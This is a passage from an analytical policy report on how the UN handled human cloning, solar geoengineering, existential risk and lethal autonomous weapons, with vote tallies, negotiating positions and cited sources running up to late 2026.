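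Delegates also suggested compromises, according to the United Nations summary of the 2002 debate. One was a convention that would bind all parties on reproductive cloning and let each state opt in or out of further limits. Another was a permanent ban on reproductive cloning with a temporary ban on research cloning. Neither settled the dispute, and the Sixth Committee postponed the matter for a year.

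### From a treaty to a declaration

By the autumn of 2003 the Sixth Committee had two rival drafts. Costa Rica's, with 45 sponsors including the United States, asked for a treaty against all human cloning. Belgium's had 14 sponsors, including Britain, China and Japan. It would have required states to ban reproductive cloning but let them choose whether to ban, suspend or regulate other forms. France and Germany sponsored neither draft.

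Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to adjourn the debate for two years so that states could study the issue and look for consensus. Belgium supported the motion, even though it meant setting aside its own draft, because it thought a vote on either text would be divisive. It may also have expected to lose. The states that wanted a total ban always had more votes, though never enough for broad consensus or a worldwide treaty, according to the Associated Press' *U.N. Divided* (2005). Spain objected that Iran was presenting a substantive decision as a procedural motion, the United Nations reported. The motion passed by one vote, with Britain, China, France, Germany, Japan and Russia in favour and the United States against.

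That December, supporters of a total ban tried to reopen the matter in the full Assembly, which agreed by consensus to shorten the delay to one year. The British delegate said his country would never join a treaty that aimed to ban therapeutic cloning worldwide, according to the United Nations' *GENERAL ASSEMBLY DECIDES TO INCLUDE ITEM ON REPRODUCTIVE CLONING IN ITS AGENDA*.

The two camps were no closer in 2004. Delegates waited until after the American presidential election in November, and Italy then offered a compromise, as Progress Educational Trust's *UN sidesteps international cloning ban* describes. Its text became the basis for a non-binding declaration, which replaced both treaty proposals. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* records the main votes:

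| Date | Body | Question | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2003 | Sixth Committee | Adjourn the debate for two years | 80 | 79 | 15 |
| 18 February 2005 | Sixth Committee | Recommend the declaration | 71 | 35 | 43 |
| 8 March 2005 | General Assembly | Adopt the declaration | 84 | 34 | 37 |

The declaration asks states to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. This could mean that all cloning is incompatible with these principles, or that states should ban only the forms that are incompatible. South Africa, which abstained, thought the ambiguity was deliberate and left states free to continue research. Britain, China and India voted against the text because others could read it as a total ban. Norway, which prohibited both kinds of cloning at home, also voted against it because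 the text lacked consensus.

According to the United Nations record of the final debate, Britain blamed the loss of a treaty on the "intransigence" of states that would not let others permit research, while Costa Rica blamed a small group that rejected any reference to human life. France and Germany, which had started the process together, ended on opposite sides. Germany voted for the declaration, but its delegate had called the committee vote no cause for celebration because fewer than half the members had supported the text (United Nations' *LEGAL COMMITTEE RECOMMENDS UN DECLARATION ON HUMAN CLONING TO GENERAL ASSEMBLY* (2005)). The final vote also fell short of half, with 84 of 191 members in favour.

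Supporters of a total ban could perhaps have used their majority to start treaty negotiations. But Britain had already refused to join a treaty banning all cloning, and China, Japan and South Korea also wanted to keep research cloning legal under strict controls. European governments had shown that a smaller group could agree to ban reproductive cloning alone when they adopted a binding protocol in 1998, three years before the UN talks began.

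### Two attempts to commission a study

The best-known method of solar geoengineering would use aircraft to spray sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, imitating the cooling effect of a volcanic eruption. According to POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a July 2026 briefing for the British Parliament, this method is thought to be cheaper and technically easier than others, and it might reduce climate risk globally while increasing it in some regions. One country might also start using it without others' consent, which could lead to conflict.

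Switzerland has twice taken solar geoengineering to the UN Environment Assembly, where all UN members meet in Nairobi to guide the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and seek consensus on resolutions. In 2019 Switzerland and about ten other countries asked for a report on the state of research, the risks and possible ways to govern the technology. Their draft resolution also covered removing carbon dioxide from the air.

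The United States, Saudi Arabia and Brazil objected. The sponsors reduced the request to a compilation of existing research and a list of UN bodies that had adopted resolutions on the subject, but the three countries still refused, as Scientific American's *U.S. Blocks U.N. Resolution on Geoengineering* (2019) reported. Switzerland withdrew the draft on 13 March, after nearly two weeks of talks, according to Schneider, a campaigner at the Heinrich Böll Foundation.

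Several disputes lay behind the refusal. Salata Institute's *Perspectives on the UNEA resolution* describes disagreement over three points:

- Forum: some states wanted the Environment Assembly to commission the study, and others preferred the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments.
- Scope: the study could cover environmental effects and governance, or concentrate on whether the methods would work on the climate.
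- Purpose: some states wanted oversight, while others wanted to avoid undue restrictions.

In public, the United States and Saudi Arabia gave narrower reasons for their opposition. They said they disliked the draft's references to the severity of climate change and to a recent IPCC report, according to Legal Planet's *Governing geoengineering at the United Nations* (2019), which seems sceptical of this explanation. Nordot later reported that critics had accused the two countries of wanting to keep their own research free from oversight. The dispute over purpose makes this accusation plausible, but it is unproven.

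In 2024 Switzerland tried again, with Monaco and Guinea. The new draft dealt only with solar geoengineering and called for an expert group to report on its possible applications, risks and ethics. This time much of the opposition came from countries that wanted stricter limits. African states, supported by Mexico, Colombia, Fiji and Vanuatu, wanted governments to agree not to use the technology at all.

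Their case rested on several dangers, which *Solar Geoengineering Is a Dangerous Distraction*, by Mulugetta, Bhebhe and Hällström, set out after the meeting. Spraying could change the Indian monsoon and make droughts in the Sahel more frequent, and stopping suddenly would cause rapid warming. African governments would probably have little say over its use, and fossil-fuel companies could use the prospect of it to delay cuts in emissions. ETC Group's *A solar geoengineering Trojan horse at UNEA-6* (2024) added that advocates of geoengineering might use the expert group to become the main authorities on the subject, whatever the sponsors intended.

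Supporters of UN involvement could reply that refusing a study would not stop the work. Hassan (2024) points out in *A Controversial SRM Resolution Was Withdrawn at UNEA-6* that private companies were already entering an unregulated field. A UN report might also have given better information to governments without research programmes. But delegates could not agree whether the report should examine possible benefits as well as risks and uncertainties, and the sponsors withdrew the draft on 29 February.

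Nobody submitted another draft at the next Environment Assembly, in December 2025, but delegates discussed the subject informally (Hassan and Thompson 2025, *UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM*). In April 2026 the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment. In May a UNEP working paper concluded that the evidence did not support solar geoengineering as a viable climate solution, but recommended more research. *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* (Church 2026), a campaigner's article, welcomed the conclusion but criticised the recommendation, arguing that more research might make the technology seem normal.

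The Convention on Biological Diversity, which the United States has never joined, is another possible forum. In 2010 its parties agreed that no climate-related geoengineering that might affect biodiversity should take place until there was an adequate scientific basis for it, with an exception for small controlled experiments. This may help explain the resistance to a study, since a favourable one could weaken the case for keeping the moratorium. The parties took up the subject again in Yerevan in October 2026. *Conference Of the Parties #17 of the Convention On Biological Diversity* (Roguski, 2026), a partisan activist's newsletter written during the meeting, before the outcome was known, described a split between African and Pacific states that wanted tighter wording and states that wanted to protect national research.

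### When a limited step looks like permission

Many of the states that blocked these proposals agreed that the subject was serious. They disagreed about what a limited first step would do. For supporters of the narrow cloning treaty, a partial ban was better than none. Some of their opponents thought it would be worse, because it would appear to approve of the research it left out. The positions in the cloning debate suggest roughly these preferences:

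| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that permitted research cloning | Narrow ban | No treaty | Total ban |
| Strict supporters of a total ban | Total ban | No treaty | Narrow ban |
| Norway in 2002 | Total ban | Narrow ban | No treaty |

If most supporters of a total ban had ranked the outcomes as Norway did, the narrow treaty could have passed. Liechtenstein was in effect trying to persuade them to. But some supporters may also have been bargaining. The shared wish to ban reproductive cloning gave them leverage, which they would have lost by agreeing to a separate treaty.

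The 2024 geoengineering dispute was similar, except that the limited step was a study. States that wanted a ban on use feared that an official assessment would give the technology credibility. In 2019 the opponents had feared the opposite, that a study might lead to restrictions. Making the proposal more modest therefore did little to help, and the 2019 draft failed even after its sponsors reduced it to a compilation of existing material.

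Disputes over which body should study a technology can have the same cause. A state that expects the scientists on one body to be cautious, or the delegates on another to favour a ban, has a reason to care which one does the study. A state can also have legitimate grounds for objecting to a particular body, since several already had some responsibility for geoengineering and their work might overlap.

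### How far the major powers were responsible

The United States had considerable influence in both cases. It pressed hard for a vote on the total cloning ban in 2003, RFE/RL reported, and worked behind the scenes for the 2005 declaration, according to The Washington Times (2005). The ban it wanted in 2003 was stricter than US law (The Washington Times, 2003). Religious groups and cultural conservatives supported the Bush administration's position, so domestic politics probably explains that position better than international competition does.

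The voting on cloning did not follow military alliances. Britain, Japan and South Korea opposed the declaration, as did China. The United States voted for it, and Russia told the UN it had intended to do the same. Costa Rica suspected that pharmaceutical companies expected to profit from research cloning, and some governments may also have hoped to benefit commercially. But Germany had argued that competition was a reason for a treaty, because a binding rule would stop less scrupulous laboratories from gaining an advantage.

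American interests are harder to rule out as a cause of the outcome on geoengineering. In 2019 the United States helped block a study supported by a varied group of smaller states, possibly to protect its own freedom to do research. In 2024, though, the African-led opposition might have been enough to stop the draft whatever the major powers did.

Both subjects received attention at the UN. Cloning had sponsors, expert hearings and more than three years of debate, and Switzerland raised geoengineering twice. In the cloning talks, the General Assembly could not agree on a mandate to negotiate because its members wanted different treaties.

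## Existential risk on the UN's agenda up to 2024

Governments took both human cloning and solar geoengineering to the UN by name. None seems to have done the same for existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The UN's founders had one catastrophe in mind, another world war, and PreventionWeb's *Global governance and global catastrophic risks* describes how the range of human-made dangers has widened since. Delegates discussed some of those dangers separately, nuclear war above all, but rarely as a class of events that could end or cripple civilisation and that governments might prepare for together.

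### Counting mentions

For *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers* (2020), the New Zealand researchers Boyd and Wilson searched the UN Digital Library, the organisation's online archive, for mentions of existential risks. They found 97, of which 67 (69 per cent) concerned nuclear war, leaving 30 for all other dangers and for existential risk as a category. They thought this attention inadequate and urged member states to press for UN action on artificial intelligence, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanoes, as those states had already done on nuclear war and on asteroids and other near-Earth objects.

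Thirty mentions is very few for an archive of that size. Delegations could have found plenty of material elsewhere. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) counted 3,437 documents in the research literature. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a count of mentions and the second, made five years later, is a count of whole publications.

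Counting words can also miss relevant discussions, since delegates may spend weeks on inspections of germ laboratories without calling a pandemic an existential risk. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge allowed for this in their bibliography by including any publication about a risk that is global and catastrophic in scale, whatever words it uses. Word counts can include too much as well, because a low-lying island state that calls sea-level rise an existential threat usually means a threat to its own existence, not to humanity's.

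A mention also doesn't commit anyone to anything. Boyd and Wilson seem to have been aware of this, since *Existential Risk*, a commentary on their article by risk advisers, quotes their advice that analysis "should move beyond the statistics of rhetoric" to what governments do. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Kemp and Rhodes, 2020) took that approach and mapped how international governance covers each hazard. Such a study counts the biological and chemical weapons conventions as governance of a catastrophic risk, even if no delegate ever uses the phrase. The figure of 97 is therefore better evidence that the UN neglected the category than that it neglected each danger within it.

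### What officials told interviewers

Word counts cannot explain the neglect. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, asked people who might know. Between late 2019 and the end of 2020 they interviewed 16 people who worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the UN or the European Commission, and others worked for companies or civil society groups. The interviews lasted between 30 and 80 minutes and covered the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well current governance would cope, and what stood in the way of better governance. Nathan and Hyams then coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into four themes:

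| Theme | Common view | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scepticism | Existing arrangements would not cope, and governments act only after a disaster | In late 2019 a government adviser feared that the world would take pandemics seriously only once one had happened |
| Realism | Strategic rivalry and short-term incentives limit what officials can do | A UN health official expected countries that make a scarce product to supply their own citizens first, whatever they had agreed |
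| Influence | One person can still change policy, especially early on and through the choice of words | An interviewee helped a congressional aide alter a few words in a directive, which led to significant spending on ethics research |
| Governance outside government | Scientists, funders and companies may offer more hope than states | One interviewee placed the real decisions with development banks, pension funds, insurers and other investors |

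One interviewee, an intergovernmental civil servant, thought that staff at the World Bank and the World Health Organization had little incentive to look at risk, and that they responded to member states' mandates, the "24-h news cycle", and "nasty institutional competitors" in other UN agencies that might win a bigger budget or mandate. On this account, an official who wants to work on a remote danger first needs a government to ask for the work, and governments have similar problems. Another interviewee, who had moved from government research to civil society, compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs.

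The interviewees disagreed about whether "global catastrophic risk" was a useful label. One thought it scared senior leaders and sounded too far-fetched to officials whose job is to manage risk, and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another hoped that within three to five years they could use the phrase with a four-star general without sounding like a "doomsday prepper". Nathan and Hyams suspect that the label puts off officials who could make small changes quietly, but that it might help build the public concern needed for larger ones.

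Nathan and Hyams make a distinction similar to the one between inattention and rivalry. They argue that some neglect is almost accidental, because overstretched people have no established terms for the subject and no deadline that forces them to deal with it. Better procedures could correct this without threatening anyone's interests. Other failures come from military and economic competition or electoral pressure, and powerful institutions will resist attempts to fix them. Nathan and Hyams do not estimate each kind's share of the problem.

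Sixteen interviews are too few to settle that, and Nathan and Hyams do not claim their findings apply to all policymakers. They recruited through trusted contacts who then suggested others, and not everyone they interviewed worked directly on catastrophic risk. Officials are also more comfortable saying they had no time than saying they did not think the subject was worth it. The prediction about pandemics is harder to dismiss, because the adviser made it before COVID-19.

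### How other business takes up the time

The United Nations' *Annotated preliminary list of items to be included in the provisional agenda* (2025) has more than 160 items for the General Assembly session that opened in September 2025, including 40 under international peace and security and 18 under disarmament. One disarmament item, "general and complete disarmament", has 37 sub-items, of which 16 have titles about nuclear weapons or nuclear tests and one is about autonomous weapons. None of the first 163 agenda items names existential or catastrophic risk, although several deal with particular dangers, including biological weapons and climate change. Nuclear weapons predominate in the disarmament items, and Boyd and Wilson found a similar pattern in the archive.

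The burden is somewhat lighter than the number of items suggests. Seven are dormant and return only if a member state asks, including one on Israel's attack on Iraqi nuclear installations and another on Iraq's occupation of Kuwait. Many others are elections, appointments and accounts. The live items still take time, because most involve reading a report and negotiating a resolution, and a small country may have only a few diplomats to cover everything.

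The UN's crowded agenda is a poor explanation of why nobody proposed an item on existential risk, though it can explain why such an item would have received little attention. The agenda includes natural plant fibres, sustainable mountain development and a code of ethics for tourism, so a government that cared enough about existential risk could presumably have added that too.

Wars and other emergencies compete for attention differently, by taking up ministers' and ambassadors' time at short notice. In *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to 'Human Proof' Our Global Governance System*, a paper for the UN's university, Day (2024) compares governments to a firefighter with one hose and several fires. He thought the world had forgotten the war in Ethiopia and was forgetting the one in Ukraine because everyone was by then focused on Gaza. Day puts much of this down to psychology. People judge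 a risk by their own experience, and nobody has experienced human extinction. They also struggle to care a thousand times more about something a thousand times worse. These habits affect voters and ministers everywhere, so they cannot explain why the UN took up some remote dangers, such as asteroids, and not others.

Turnover makes it harder to sustain work on slow-moving subjects. Diplomats usually leave New York after a few years, and the Assembly elects a new president every year. Its members have asked for recommendations to strengthen the "institutional memory" of the president's office, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*, a guide to one committee's work.

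A new body also needs funding, so its supporters have to persuade the Assembly's budget committee. According to Camelli and Marani's paper on the UN's current reform programme, *Why Member State Engagement Needs to Be at the Heart of UN80* (2025), the committee customarily decides by consensus, which makes even minor technical changes politically sensitive. An office for catastrophic risk could therefore win a comfortable majority in the Assembly and still be held up over funding. The UN's deepest recent budget cuts came in 2025 and later, so they can't explain the neglect that Boyd and Wilson found.

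Bargaining in blocs probably also favours established subjects. Developing countries negotiate largely through the Group of 77, and European Union members usually coordinate their positions. A bloc that has argued about debt or disarmament for decades already has an agreed position. On a new subject, its members must first agree among themselves, and they may prefer to concentrate on bargaining for something they already want. Small groups of delegates can advance a new subject without waiting for the blocs to agree. Camelli and Marani describe how Germany and Namibia, which led the negotiations for the 2024 Summit of the Future, helped define which options were acceptable before most governments had debated them. A new subject's chances then depend heavily on whether the negotiators favour it.

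### The Secretary-General as sponsor

Campaigners outside government had been trying for some years to get existential risk onto the UN's agenda. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), a research centre in Oxford, called for more international attention to it. Together First's *How to save the world* (2019) describes a plan by a coalition of civil society groups to consult widely, draw up a "to-do" list of reforms for dealing with global risks, and then campaign for them.

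Their opportunity came in 2020, when the UN turned 75 and its members asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, how to take the organisation forward. He answered on 10 September 2021 with his report "Our Common Agenda", in which he wrote that some risks were now existential and called for an effort to define and identify them better. His examples included a biological attack, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, a nuclear event, and technology "gone awry" for lack of ethical and legal limits. The philosopher Toby Ord, author of a well-known book on existential risk, was among the outside experts who advised him.

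The main proposals were these, according to finm and ab (2021), in *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, which they wrote for effective altruists, a movement with a strong interest in the subject:

- an Emergency Platform, which would bring together governments, UN agencies and others in any sufficiently large crisis, whatever its cause, but would not be a permanent body
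- a Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report every five years
- a Futures Laboratory to assess the long-term effects of policies and report on catastrophic risks
- a Special Envoy for Future Generations, and a declaration on the duties of states towards them
- a new role for the Trusteeship Council, which had been inactive since the last UN trust territory became independent in 1994, as a forum acting on behalf of future generations

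Guterres also called large-scale disinformation an existential risk to humanity. finm and ab considered this a misuse of the term. Governments can more easily accept a term that covers everything from extinction to false news, but such a broad term is less useful for deciding what to do first.

They were hopeful about the proposals because "every country cares about its continued existence", though they warned that ambitious talk at the UN usually leads to little. Day gives a reason to doubt that a shared interest in survival is enough. Protection from an existential risk benefits every country, including those that contribute nothing, so each government can hope that others will provide it. Too little then gets done, even if all of them want it. This problem is milder for a report or a summit, which costs little, than for a ban on a profitable technology.

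In 2023 the UN's disaster-risk office set out to define the risks. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) examined which of the 302 hazards in the office's existing catalogue could grow into a global catastrophe. They defined a global catastrophic risk as one that could kill at least a tenth of the world's population, or change humanity's course, but from which people could recover. By their estimate, COVID-19 had killed about 0.1 per cent of the world's population, roughly a hundredth of the death toll in their definition.

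They reviewed the literature, held two expert consultations, and used 254 responses to a survey of specialists. Ten hazards emerged:

| Type | Hazards that could escalate globally |
|---|---|
| Geological | Volcanic gases and aerosols |
| Biological | Deadly pandemics; antimicrobial resistance; harmful algal blooms |
| Technological | Nuclear agents and nuclear winter; radiation agents; infrastructure disruption; hazards of the internet of things |
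| Social | International armed conflict; environmental damage from conflict |

Stauffer and colleagues added climate change and AI separately, as processes that could create or amplify other hazards. They had to add AI because the catalogue did not seem to include hazards related to it, which suggests that UN risk planning, at least in this office, paid little attention to AI before 2023. The results also depend heavily on the catalogue and on who answered the survey. The specialists judged whether a hazard could escalate, which is a much weaker claim than that it is likely to. The hazards they identified include algal blooms, which few people would consider a threat to civilisation.

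The initiative came partly from outside the UN. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank, paid for the literature review and the survey. Two of the seven authors worked there, and two others worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Specialists had got existential risk into a UN publication, but one that didn't require member states' agreement.

### What governments kept in the Pact for the Future

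Member states had to take a position at the Summit of the Future, which Guterres had wanted in 2023 and which took place in September 2024. Their negotiators worked on a single text, the Pact for the Future, from a first draft issued that January. Existential risk stayed in the text from start to finish, while the Emergency Platform gradually disappeared:

| Document | On existential risk | On the Emergency Platform |
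|---|---|---|
| "Our Common Agenda", September 2021 | A call to define and identify extreme, catastrophic and existential risks | Guterres would work with states to set one up |
| Guterres's policy brief, March 2023 | A list of possible shocks, from pandemics to a major event in outer space | The Assembly would give him standing authority to convene one automatically |
| First draft of the pact, January 2024 | A warning in the introduction | States would ask him to develop protocols for convening platforms |
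| Final pact, September 2024 | A similar warning in the introduction | No platform; he is to consider ways to improve the UN's response to "complex global shocks" within existing authority |

If anything, the warning in the Pact for the Future became a little stronger during drafting. The first draft described risks as potentially catastrophic and existential. In the final version, leaders said they faced "rising catastrophic and existential risks", many of them caused by human choices. But none of the pact's 56 actions deals with existential risk as a category. The pact includes separate commitments on nuclear weapons and other specific dangers, and it covers AI mainly in the Global Digital Compact, one of its two annexes.

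The negotiators also told Guterres not to duplicate the work of UN bodies that already had mandates to respond to emergencies. Presumably some governments did not want a Secretary-General who could decide for himself when a crisis was large enough to summon everyone. The proposal had a prominent sponsor, its own policy brief and months of negotiation, so inattention does not explain this result well. Rivalry between the major powers is at most part of the explanation, because governments of all sizes guard their control over what the UN may do in their name.

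The Assembly adopted the pact on 22 September without a vote on the text. Russia had proposed an amendment against interference in matters of domestic jurisdiction, but members voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it. As in the cloning debate, a procedural motion settled the matter, this time against a permanent member of the Security Council, which has no veto in the Assembly. The major powers could let the pact pass because it did not bind them.

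Governments adopted the declaration on future generations as the pact's other annex. Appointing the envoy took longer, and in June 2025 *No second to spare* (Sethi, 2025) still described the post as "soon to be" filled. Sethi suggested that the envoy might convene a series of summits on reducing existential risk, with simulation exercises like those leaders took part in at the Nuclear Security Summits.

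### Whether present dangers are a distraction

The developing countries in the Group of 77 had other priorities for the summit. They wanted progress on development finance and debt, and a larger say in the international financial institutions. Someone who thinks that humanity might not survive the century may see these as everyday business that keeps governments from what matters most. Day writes in this spirit when he urges leaders to get their "noses off the grindstone of crisis management".

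A government that cannot pay for its hospitals could reply that managing the crisis is its job. Poverty, debt and climate damage are already killing people, whereas experts can only guess at the probability of most existential catastrophes. Anyone who calls the present harms a distraction is assuming that existential risks are more important, which is the point in dispute.

How much attention existential risk deserves depends heavily on its estimated probability. Day reports Ord's estimate as a one in six chance of a humanity-ending catastrophe in the next hundred years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.18 per cent a year, or an average of roughly 15 million deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people. Stauffer and colleagues give a range of 6 to 20 million deaths for the whole COVID-19 pandemic. On those figures, existential risk would deserve a great deal of attention even from someone who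 cares only about people alive today. If the true chance is a hundred times smaller, the average falls to about 130,000 deaths a year, and many ordinary problems are worse. The average would also be lower if some of the catastrophes Ord has in mind left survivors, as they would. The comparison leaves out how far governments could reduce either kind of harm, which matters just as much for deciding where to spend money.

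In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise the people who make such estimates. They argue that the field's dominant "techno-utopian approach" defines existential risk as the loss of vast future value, using utilitarian and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share. They call it undemocratic for a small group to speak for humanity on this basis, especially when its views suit elites who are adding to the risks. Cremer and Kemp study existential risk themselves, and they question who should define it and how, rather than whether it deserves attention. Their criticism is particularly awkward at the UN because most member states are developing countries, and few of the field's leading institutes are in those countries.

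The two sets of priorities also overlap more than the argument suggests. Stauffer and colleagues treat disaster as the product of a hazard, the people and property exposed to it, and their vulnerability. Poor health care makes an outbreak more likely to become a pandemic, so money for clinics can count as both development and protection against catastrophe. The overlap is much smaller for AI. Debt relief would do little to stop someone in a rich country from building a dangerous system, and a delegation with time for only one of the two subjects still has to choose.

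### Displacement or low priority

Crowding out implies that governments would have dealt with existential risk if other matters had not taken up their time. They may instead have thought it unimportant, in which case a shorter agenda would have made no difference. Boyd and Wilson's count fits both explanations, because either would make the words they counted rare. Several of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees blamed a lack of time, but they were describing their work in general, not a specific proposal that other business had displaced.

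An emergency can push a subject off the UN's agenda or bring it forward, depending on whether people see a connection between the two. The timing does not fit well with the idea that crises simply crowd out existential risk. Boyd and Wilson did their search before the worst of the pandemic and before the full-scale war in Ukraine. The UN's next few years were among its busiest in decades, yet it still produced "Our Common Agenda", the list of escalating hazards and the warning in the pact. COVID-19 took up an enormous amount of official time, but it also gave Guterres his best argument for preparing for something worse. Speeches on AI at the UN also increased in 2026 while several wars continued.

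Low priority among governments is therefore the more likely explanation for the years before 2021, since many smaller subjects got onto the agenda. Displacement may still have mattered a little, particularly for small missions that could not spare a diplomat for a subject with no deadline. Researchers could test this by asking delegations whether they had ever prepared a proposal on catastrophic risk and then dropped it, and why.

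After 2021 existential risk had a sponsor in the Secretary-General, who can propose ideas but has no vote. Camelli and Marani found that UN reforms from 2005 to 2017 progressed only when member states were closely involved and the Secretariat gave strong political leadership. Switzerland was prepared to bring geoengineering back after a defeat, and Australia was prepared to take the test ban to New York. No government had done the same for existential risk by the time of the summit.

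## Talks on autonomous weapons, 2013–2026

By 2024, governments had been discussing autonomous weapons for a decade, most of that time in an expert group created for the purpose, whereas existential risk had no government sponsor at the UN. In November 2026 the states in the weapons talks agreed to write an international instrument, but they did not agree that it would be a treaty.

### What the weapons are, and why the subject went to Geneva

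A lethal autonomous weapons system selects and attacks a target without a person approving the strike. Once someone activates it, it looks for anything that matches a stored description of the target. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that the operator may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Many armed drones do not qualify, because a pilot steers them remotely and decides when to fire. A weapon can also be autonomous without AI. The Brazilian report *Rússia atrapalha negociação na ONU para regular armas autônomas* (Folha de Pernambuco) gives anti-personnel mines as an old example.

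Governments have worked on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in a Group of Governmental Experts, the GGE on LAWS. As of December 2025, the group's *Rolling text* (2025) covered combinations of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The September 2026 version excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the specific target and the time, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). A missile that steers itself towards a ship chosen by an officer would presumably be excluded, but a drone that patrols an area looking for tanks would be covered.

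The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its parties can add a protocol for each type of weapon. In 1995 they banned blinding lasers before any army had used them, and supporters of rules on autonomous weapons cite that ban as a precedent. The main military powers are among the convention's 128 parties. But the parties decide by consensus and last adopted a protocol in 2003, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), an article from a group that campaigns for a treaty.

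Blinding lasers were easier to negotiate over than autonomous weapons because they were one kind of device with a narrow use, and armies could give them up without changing how they fought. Engineers can add autonomy to drones, missiles, boats and guns, and some armed forces expect to rely on it.

### From expert meetings to a draft text

In 2013 the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, Christof Heyns, called for national moratoriums on autonomous weapons. That November the parties to the convention agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts the following year. They held three such meetings between 2014 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and then set up the formal expert group, which any party can attend.

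In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles from the group. The principles affirm that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. They do not specify which weapons are unlawful. In 2021 the Sixth Review Conference told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (quoted in GGE on LAWS, 2022).

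In 2023, the parties gave the group the narrower task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW, 2025). The word "instrument" is useful to diplomats because it can mean either a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. The parties excluded civil society groups from their discussions on this mandate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

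The General Assembly also took up the subject in 2023, when it asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Its 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, called on the parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The draft that the First Committee approved on 29 October 2026 went further, calling on them to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained, as The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports.

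The United States had voted for the 2023 resolution, which called for much less. The later resolution's stronger wording may explain why it changed its vote, but the change of administration in 2025 probably contributed.

The figure of 163 overstates support for a treaty, because the resolution did not specify that the instrument should be binding. Stop Killer Robots published a better measure, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, midway through the November conference. If all 98 are parties to the convention, they make up about three-quarters of its membership.

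The Netherlands chaired the expert group from 2024 and revised a single draft between sessions. In September 2025, 42 states called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 supported using it as one, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). At the start of the last session, the chair reminded delegates that their task was to agree on elements, "nothing less, but also nothing more", according to a UN (2026) transcript. The delegates adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

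Under the elements, states would:

- use autonomous weapons only under responsible human command
- suitably limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of an operation
- make it possible, where feasible, to stop or disable a weapon
- guard against bias in data and AI models, and against operators trusting the machine too readily.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, argued in a working paper that the group had restated general principles without agreeing on what to prohibit or restrict. A ban on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict had wide support but was left out of the final text. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also said the report failed to reflect all the group's progress, but considered it a good enough foundation for negotiations.

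### Whether existing law is enough

Humanitarian law already requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The United States argued in a working paper of 4 November that nobody had shown a need for further legal limits, and that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians. It preferred a non-binding document because governments could apply it without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology and military practice changed.

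The ICRC replies that existing law is hard to apply to a weapon whose effects the user cannot predict or limit. A commander has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, which is hard to do without knowing what the weapon will strike, or where and when. A News reports that the UN human rights office has also questioned whether machines can make such complex assessments, and asked who would answer for their mistakes. The office warned that unless governments ban autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals could obtain them.

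The American point about precision is reasonable, since a machine that reliably recognised an ambulance could save lives. But it supports allowing some autonomous weapons, which the ICRC would also do. The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest.

The demand for proof that new law is necessary is hard to meet before the weapons are widely used, because the best evidence would be attacks that had gone wrong. Governments banned blinding lasers without waiting for such evidence. Governments can easily revise a voluntary document, but they can also easily abandon it.

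By agreeing on the elements, states also accepted that the general rules needed spelling out for these weapons. If existing law already requires such limits, a protocol repeating them should add little to a law-abiding state's obligations. The United States could answer that other governments might interpret a new text more strictly than it intended, or that rivals would sign and then cheat. Cheating would be hard to detect, since the same drone might fly under remote control one day and choose its own targets the next. Partly for this reason, Vaynman and Volpe suggested regulating how states use military AI, which the elements mostly do. In November, however, the governments reportedly objected to binding rules in general rather than to any particular inspection scheme.

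### What governments proposed

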